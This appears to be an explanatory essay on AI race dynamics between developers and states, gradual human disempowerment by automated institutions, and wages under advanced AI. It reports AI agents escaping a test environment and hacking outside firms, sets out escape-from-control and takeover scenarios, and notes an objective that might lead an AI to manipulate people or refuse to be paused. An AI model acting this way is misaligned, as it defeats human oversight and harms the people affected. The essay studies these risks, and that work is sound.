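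The argument is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race, when a developer has good reason to think somebody will deploy within days or weeks. It is weaker for the years before that.

Developers who each trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a further reason to rush. If the rival's system in the example had only a 70% chance of being safe, finishing first would lower the developer's risk of losing 200 by 10 percentage points, a gain of 20. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who fear AI most may race hardest. The paper cites as an example Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

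The paper predicts that a voluntary pause would fail because it wouldn't change these payoffs, and proposes sharing the prize instead. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the market would make each developer wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. A treaty would have to enforce the sharing after one side had won, when the winner would have the least reason to comply.

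### When states would rather stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add the option to pause, which the suicide region leaves out. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If only one races, it is more likely to win. The winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced, and no chance if it paused. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

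For evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, both states race when a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, they are in a trust dilemma, where pausing together and racing together are both stable. Pausing is more attractive when there is less to win. It is also more attractive when states are uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

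When one state is ahead and likely to win anyway, it may pause to avoid a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees its one chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and it is close to what American critics of a slowdown fear from China.

A government that took human extinction seriously would presumably put C well above 1.6, so by this reckoning a mutual pause should be within reach. But C depends on how leaders perceive the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that C has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and new government safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technological lead. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of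 Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The model lets states choose only once, so neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic because it treats even winning alone as very dangerous. In its illustrative payoffs, two states that hold back get 10 each, two that race get 1 each, and if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p exceeds 2p + (1 − p), which happens when p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. A state could therefore cooperate on fairly weak evidence of its rival's good faith.

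The 11% comes entirely from the assumption that mutual restraint is five times as good as winning. Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that believes building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state with these beliefs that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence.

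Much of the disagreement between these papers is about what a developer expects its rival to do while it waits. If the rival will deploy regardless, waiting gives up the benefit of winning without preventing any harm. If the rival would also wait, waiting can be the better choice when the danger is large compared with that benefit. Nobody has measured these beliefs or payoffs for real companies and governments, so we can't tell from the models which case applies to them.

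### What companies said in 2026

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began openly calling for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic became the first of these companies to ask for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

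A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives and that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

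The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". That description fits a trust dilemma as well as a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called it. It is a prisoner's dilemma if a company would still race when confident that all the others were holding back, and the signatories didn't say whether they would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing would be "in everyone's interest" as models become more capable, which suggests a trust dilemma if he meant it.

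In September, Amodei called for pacing the frontier, meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. By then, the July letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's call changes what a company gains by speeding up or contains a commitment that anyone could check. They may still matter if the companies are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing depends on what each company expects the others to do. Public statements can shift those expectations a little, because a chief executive who calls for restraint and then races loses some credibility. Katzke and Futerman regard such statements as a weak form of commitment, and doubt that any realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat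 to a state's survival.

### What governments offered

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Gan describes as follows:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
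- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the phrase "morally binding" and mentions that federal legislation could follow.

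A company gains as much from speeding up after signing the accord as it did before, so in Gan's model the signatories race just as hard. If the audits made safety research more productive, the companies would race faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Even if the four layers became law, each company could still choose its speed.

Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, the accord could help indirectly in two ways. Better controls might speed up safety progress, which makes pacing easier to sustain. The external auditors might also help rivals learn about a company's internal models sooner. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them. Auditors can check whether the four layers exist and work, but companies haven't agreed on a pace for them to check.

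The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts could help companies agree on how large the danger is. But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company that speeds up loses nothing under it. It is also hard to check whether signatories have kept a promise to test "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and they include some of the rivals that the signatories would most need to watch.

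Britain plans to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal and contains no obligations that could change a company's incentives. Independent checks could help pace AI development if governments also agreed on what inspectors should measure, such as the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research.

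### Would China pause, and who would benefit?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has objected that China would not pause. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued similarly in 2025 against the proposed ban on superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. It concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

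This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but the July letter asked for tools to support an international effort, in which the United States could slow down only if China did too. Katzke and Futerman add that China would have reasons to fear a race, including losing control of its own systems. Alibaba's plans show that a Chinese company is racing while others race, but not what China would do under an agreement it could verify.

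China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. Axios reported that they are closing the gap with American systems and spreading advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model has only two players. A third developer that refused to slow down could push the frontier past the safety threshold while the other two held back.

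Another objection is that restraint would protect the companies already at the top. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly serve incumbent firms and their profits. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter, which gives critics a reason to be suspicious. The accord also has companies meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise concerns under competition law.

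Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms could pace themselves without government intervention. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up, so the leader doesn't profit from keeping its rival behind. This only partly answers the objection, because their model doesn't allow new firms to enter the market. Gan suggests the law should treat agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Smaller companies would still be free to catch up if a rule applied only to developers at the frontier, but a rule that required costly audits of everyone could shut them out.

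### Checking that rivals hold back

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, draws on arms control research, which finds that inspections often fail because they reveal either too little to prove that a state is complying or so much that they expose its military secrets. Agreements work best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that are not used throughout the economy.

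Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet these conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that other states could see with satellites and other remote monitoring. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks. They admit that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them use much smaller data centres.

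Commercial AI development is harder to monitor. A satellite can reveal the size of a data centre, but not whether the company has moved computing power from serving customers to capability research. To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would need records from inside the company or from its chips. The line between serving customers and doing research is blurred further because AI systems now do much of the research. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, so the product that customers buy is also a research tool.

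There has been some progress on access. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, could track research inside companies and report it before deployment. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, but it covered misalignment, not whether companies were keeping to a pace. The signatories of the July letter also requested help with developing the tools, which implies that they did not think they had a complete system ready to use.

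Rivals can slow down together even with imperfect verification. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, an 11% chance that the rival is complying is enough to justify holding back. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a joint slowdown can hold even if detecting a cheat takes years, provided the hazard is well above the lower cutoff. Both results assume that each side already sees the danger as large. A government that thinks the danger is small would want much stronger proof before it held back, and would be less willing to open its own data centres to give its rival the same proof.

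## How automated economies could drift away from human interests

Even if developers agreed on a safe pace, people could later lose control of society without any person or AI trying to take it. Managers, voters and officials might hand AI one task after another because each handover benefits them, then find that they can't take any of the tasks back. In a 2021 story about automated firms, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, described one way this could happen. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the idea to culture and the state.

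### The production web, step by step

*TASRA* describes a fictional "production web", a group of automated firms that trade mostly with one another and end up using resources that people need. Critch's earlier post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), explains why each step in this scenario leads to the next.

Management software spreads first, because firms whose managers still make decisions themselves are slower and lose business. One company then develops a version that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly everyone at the most automated firms. Generous retirement packages give the former employees little reason to protest.

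Automated firms might prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster than firms run by people. They might also switch to digital currencies because banks run by people slow them down, and regulators would then lose the records they need for an audit. Competition law would offer little help because it focuses on harm to consumers, who would be enjoying cheap goods.

Each firm roughly aims to maximise production, but its real objectives are whatever its AI picked up from training on profitable business practices. As long as the firms need public goodwill, much of their output goes to people. Once nobody can shut the firms down, they no longer need that goodwill, and they use up farmland, water and even oxygen, which machines can do without.

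Some experimental evidence supports the trading step. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) put AI agents in environments where they had limited resources, needed energy to keep running, and could expand their options by producing things. Without economic instructions, the agents produced, traded and sometimes supported one another. Trade between machines may therefore need little deliberate design. But the experiments don't show that such agents would outcompete firms run by people or stop serving their owners, and the catastrophe depends on those steps.

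### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch tells the story in four versions, which differ in who does what and how quickly:

| Version | What firms automate first | How they escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs | Digital currencies leave regulators without records |
| Engineering first | Programmers' jobs | As above |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Banks automate too, and countries loosen their rules to attract the firms |
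| Flash economy | Deal-making, by organisations that run themselves | Within about a year, they win people over with free houses and favourable news |

All four end the same way. Critch calls their shared pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that the process continues when something disturbs one participant, and "agent-agnostic" means that it matters little which participant does which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anybody can walk in front. To stop one friend from going, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

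Competition sustains the production web, because firms that leave people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company may therefore achieve little. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. He says researchers still need to work out what level of pressure would be tolerable. Some processes of this kind are useful, and he would welcome one in which organisations compete to provide better regulation of AI.

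One reader of the post objected that Critch assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against a firm that automates too much. This is a good reason to expect the story to unfold more slowly and less evenly, but it prevents the ending only if the inefficient firms can survive indefinitely.

### When would a shareholder's AI turn against shareholders?

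In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano asked where in the story a firm whose AI served its shareholders would start using its resources against them. He argued that such a firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then give shareholders the profits or spend them as they wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board what was about to happen. Christiano concluded that if shareholders end up with nothing, their AI must have been misaligned.

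Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control. At first, the automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings take time and rival companies are cutting theirs, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all boards to slow down, but they fail to agree to do so, partly because competition law discourages such agreements.

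Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Critch would have called it "imperfectly aligned", since he sees alignment as a matter of degree, but he was willing to use Christiano's word. The dispute was partly about terms, but they also disagreed about how much a firm or country gains by neglecting human interests.

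Christiano thinks the gain is tiny. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the investor's wealth grows about 6,900-fold over that period, so their share falls by less than a third. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost far less than 4% of such an economy, so competition would take a very long time to push them out.

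Critch replied that small advantages can spread by imitation. If one country lets businesses that pursue only growth take over, it pulls ahead, and its rivals copy those businesses to keep up. He added that businesses with a single simple goal might cooperate with one another more easily than whole societies can. Christiano asked for an example, but Critch didn't offer a convincing case. Christiano saw no reason for competition to favour such cooperation, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money.

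The production web argument assumes that AI drifts from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it, and that checking is slow. Competition then gives boards a reason to knowingly allow the drift. A board would lose nothing by skipping the checks if the AI kept doing what its owners wanted without supervision. The scenario therefore describes how competition makes imperfect alignment dangerous, but it does not show that everyone would die if intent alignment worked.

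However, Christiano's question is only about shareholders. A firm that serves its owners perfectly can still buy up the farmland that other people live on, and people without shares or wages can't outbid it. If alignment is reliable, a production web is more likely to harm people who own nothing than to harm shareholders.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation.

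*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the premise that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. Culture also depended on people, since a set of beliefs that stopped its followers from working or staying alive would disappear with them. Tom Davidson criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he agrees with the point about culture and finds it worrying that this limit would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete.

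The next premise is that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles, including making decisions, producing culture and keeping people company. Employers would then have less reason to pay people, and governments would have less reason to represent them. This could happen even if nobody wanted the overall result, because each organisation would replace people to avoid falling behind competitors that did.

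This gives a different answer to Christiano's question. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit wrote that he expects the AI systems inside institutions to serve the institutions' interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. In this scenario, a company or ministry itself stops needing people, and its AI helps it do so efficiently without ever turning against it.

The remaining premise is that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Today, people who do badly in the market can vote for higher benefits, and people whom the government ignores can strike or campaign. Each remedy depends on people having influence in another area. If they lose influence in all three at once, each loss makes the others harder to reverse.

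Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be global and permanent. It might lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes many resources that the institutions could use for something else. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence over society's direction and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI does not prove this by itself. For example, a city's residents depend on their water company but can still replace its management.

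### One turn of the loop

In an imaginary country, food companies replace their planners, drivers and farm managers with AI. Food gets cheaper. The people who lost their jobs live on savings and benefits, and their union can no longer stop deliveries by going on strike.

Culture then changes too. AI now writes most of the country's news and entertainment because it costs less. Programmes about contaminated food and careless human inspectors attract large audiences, and the food companies like to advertise during them. The programmes are accurate, since AI does make fewer mistakes than human inspectors. Fewer and fewer viewers know anyone who has worked on a farm, and many come to see human supervision as an expensive risk.

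The government responds to this mood by replacing public hearings on land use with an AI planning system that grants permits within hours. It also collects more tax from automated firms than from wages, so ministers want to help those firms expand.

The planning system then changes the economy. A data-centre company uses the fast permits to buy land and water rights from food growers, which raises food prices. The people who suffer most have little money, no effective union and no public hearing where they can object. The company invests its profits in more automation, and the cycle repeats.

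Every AI in this example obeys its operator, and for some years a new government could reverse everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how governments might lose that ability. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to run things themselves. Switching the systems off would then be as disruptive as shutting down the power grid.

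*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a similar cycle but starts it with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats the influence of social media algorithms on politics and elections as proof that the cycle is more than speculation. That claim is too strong, because even if the algorithms did change how people vote, this would support only one link in the cycle.

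The weakest link in the food example is political. Voters usually notice when food gets expensive, and governments fear them for it.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, bases his criticism on this point. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. He says people in their scenario adapt passively as their influence shrinks, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider revolt, but they assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

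Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects more resistance this time because many of the workers under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Other workers will side with the AI companies that employ them, so the conflict could split societies.

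He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong worker protection and social security, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. AI would probably spread through these societies at different speeds and with different results.

Jedlička calls one possible outcome a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists. The calls for pacing in 2026 were a mild example of people acting on such expectations.

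These are real gaps in the original argument, and they make a smooth, unopposed slide unlikely, but they give less reason to think that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts, and AI would take away that kind of power. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. National differences may not last either. In Critch's version with adapting banks, strict countries have to loosen their rules or lose economic importance.

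Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves in time just because they often have before.

### What owners and voters could keep

Davidson's main objection is that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, a government could tax that income at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. Wiblin raised the same objection in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. He said that if people own all the AI systems, they still collectively receive everything those systems earn.

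Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence this way, because few people own much capital. But he sees this as power concentration. He estimates that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit replied that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the present king has almost no say in how to raise or spend it, though medieval kings had a large one. Property rights and taxes also work only as long as the state enforces them, so people without wages would depend on the state even more than they do now.

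Another reader pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II. The example shows that a title can survive the loss of power, but it suggests that somebody has to take the power away, which is closer to a takeover than a gradual drift.

A reply on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). However, its share structure gives public shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Control stays with other people, which fits Davidson's prediction better than Kulveit's.

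*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more direct threat to property. A human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might compete for energy, land and minerals, and sufficiently capable AI could ignore human property rights, which would make redistribution irrelevant. But AI that seizes property against its owners' wishes is misaligned, so this scenario doesn't answer Davidson.

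*How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that companies run by AI systems but owned by people will accumulate resources and perhaps control much of the economy. It relies on politics to limit the danger, because people can still elect representatives and regulate AI. This works if governments continue to act on votes when they no longer need the voters' work or taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

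Culture might weaken both safeguards by changing what people want. Davidson argues that people with money will decide which culture succeeds, because they are the customers. Kulveit responds that culture shapes what customers prefer. He notes that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power have influenced Elon Musk's thinking through anonymous accounts. One more hopeful reader suggested that if AI makes witty, engaging material cheap to produce, a small pro-human minority could make enough of it to compete with a much larger opposing side.

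### Warnings from aligned assistants

An honest AI assistant could warn people that they were about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, could miss the danger if they had such assistants. These leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the discussion of Critch's post, Carl Shulman likewise argued that the leaders of a handful of powerful countries could force a slowdown to save their own lives.

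Critch was less confident, estimating at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that even a perfectly aligned personal AI would not stop the race to the bottom. An assistant can warn a company director that automating the last human decisions is dangerous for society, but a director who holds back alone still loses business. If half of all decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty, the half who refuse can keep the race going.

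People may also not want to hear the warning. To test his view, Davidson wrote the best case he could for gradual disempowerment. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering AI that is truthful about topics that make the companies look bad. Leaders believe their own side's excuses. Eventually, people who want to stay competitive have to use AI that diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own purposes. Davidson found this case more convincing than he expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because employees of AI companies would want truthful systems for themselves.

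Warnings from AI assistants would probably prevent a few powerful people from losing everything without noticing. They would protect everyone else less, because people with no bargaining power left can do little with a warning.

Deciding whom government AI should serve is another problem. Kulveit argues that if it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up only approving decisions the AI has made. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

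### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Researchers have begun to turn these arguments into models, but the early ones assume much of what they set out to show. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting the work of AI as labour. It assumes that the human wage falls exponentially as AI does more of the work:

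w = w₀ · e^(−λL)

Here w₀ is the starting wage, L is the share of work that AI does, and λ sets how fast the wage falls. With λ at 3, for example, the wage falls to 22% of its starting level when AI does half the work. In the model, human power collapses completely once AI does everything, but this is true by definition, whatever the value of λ, because people who do no work have no labour income. The measure also leaves out political power and income from shares and benefits, which are what Davidson and Kulveit disagree about.

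*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns Kulveit's scenario into a flowchart that runs from capable AI, through widespread use and job losses, to people who cannot afford to survive. It helps show where a government could intervene, and suggests that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. It gives no probabilities for the steps.

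The most direct evidence comes from how people use AI assistants now. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an assistant was distorting a user's view of reality, replacing the user's value judgments, or leading the user to act against their values. Following an assistant's advice does not count alone, because people can sensibly defer to good advice. The potential for disempowerment rose over time, but the cause is uncertain. The paper connects this to the larger scenario by considering teams of people and AI whose decisions no longer reflect human values. If these teams outperform people working alone, they could take over important work long before AI does it without people. This link is plausible, but conversations with an assistant cannot show whether a whole society is losing control.

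Measuring that would require tracking institutions. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much agency people lose over time. *Memetic Capture* proposes an index for culture that covers who produces and selects it, who takes part and how diverse it is. Such an index could provide an early warning, but a fall in human-made content would not by itself prove that people had lost influence, because readers may prefer AI-written books and still decide for themselves what to believe.

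Another approach is to have AI systems try to preserve human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a measure of people's ability to reach their various goals, and has an AI system try to increase it across the population, with attention to fairness. This objective gives the AI many desirable incentives, but it might also lead the AI to manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper did not examine people's ability to influence one another's power, so the measure is of little use for understanding what happens when people can no longer organise a strike or vote out a government.

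## What happens to wages when AI can do most work

Gradual disempowerment begins when employers no longer need people. Wages reflect how much employers still need them, because a firm in a competitive market will pay for an extra hour of work only up to the value it adds. Automation has changed this value many times without making workers poorer on average. The economics blogger Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American's income rose by about 50% after inflation between 1974 and 2022. Economists disagree about whether wages would keep rising if machines could do nearly everything.

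### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses this model to separate the ways a new machine affects workers.

Take an accounting office that spends 20 hours a year on each of its 100 clients, half on bookkeeping and half on advice. Software takes over the bookkeeping, which displaces 1,000 hours of work. But the service now costs less, so more people buy it. If the number of clients more than doubles, the accountants will have more work than before. The office may also start offering something new, such as advice on protecting financial data.

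In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks for people always raise demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, an effect they call "reinstatement". But new tasks don't appear automatically, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow US employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks for people and slower productivity growth.

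If AI can do new tasks as soon as firms invent them, reinstatement stops. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. A "prompt engineer", for example, decides what output is needed, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things before the job existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can, could therefore do a new job as soon as the job exists.

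### What two dollars of compute does to a wage

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and AI can do an hour's worth of the same translation for $2 of compute. A client who hires the translator pays $28 more than necessary. The translator can keep clients by charging less, but the wage can't stay far above $2 unless clients will pay extra for a person's reliability or for someone to hold responsible. For identical work, the ceiling is

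w ≤ p × c

where w is the hourly wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and c is the number of units AI needs to do an hour of the work. Cheaper chips lower p, and better algorithms lower c.

The translator would probably look for another job before accepting $2. If machines needed $18 of compute and energy to do an hour of home care, care work could pay up to $18 an hour. A person's wage ceiling therefore depends on the job they can do that costs the most to automate. But other displaced workers will also want that job, and competition may push its wage well below the ceiling.

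*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which people still help produce AI. As AI improves, wages fall for workers it can replace, even if few of them lose their jobs. Wages rise faster than the economy grows for people who build AI or work alongside it. That gain depends on AI companies still needing people to build AI, which is less certain now that AI agents do some of the research.

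### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work that requires it to give up the least. Smith applies this to AI with an example in which a certain amount of compute can provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor can provide only $200 worth of care in that time. If compute is scarce, it should go to engineering, and the doctor should see the patient, even though the compute could provide five times as much care.

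The doctor's wage depends on how scarce compute is. Suppose compute becomes so abundant that the same amount costs only $10. A clinic can then buy $1,000 worth of care for $10, so a person who provides a fifth as much can charge about $2. Hiring the doctor is still worthwhile because it frees $2 of compute for something else, but comparative advantage does not ensure that $2 will cover food and rent.

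Smith replies that a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for compute, so using it for medicine will always mean giving up something else. That is a good reason to doubt that wages would fall to zero, but they could still fall too low to live on. His argument for high pay also depends on AI being limited by something that doesn't limit people equally, such as a shortage of chips rather than of energy or land, which people also need. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their owners found better uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

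Matthew Barnett works through the effect of scarce land in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using the formula

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (including AGI workers), K is physical capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, or aY/L. With a at 0.6, b at 0.3 and c at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

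| What grows 1,000-fold | What happens to the wage |
|---|---|
| Labour only | Falls by 94% |
| Labour and capital | Falls by half |
| Labour, capital and land | Stays the same |

The greatest danger to wages in this example comes from AI workers multiplying faster than the factories and railways they use. Scarce land has a much weaker effect, which technology could cancel just by doubling productivity. Barnett expects innovation to hold wages up for many years, but not forever, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

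Low wages need not mean poverty, because people can also have other income, such as returns on investments. For this reason, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that most people will live much better even as wages collapse. The paper was published by Mechanize, a company that stands to gain from automation. Whether its prediction comes true depends on who owns the machines and whether governments share the proceeds.

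### Does the list of human tasks ever end?

Korinek and Suh rank elementary tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises over time, and Φ(I) is the share of tasks below that level. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Cheap machine work therefore makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which is why people can earn more as machines improve.

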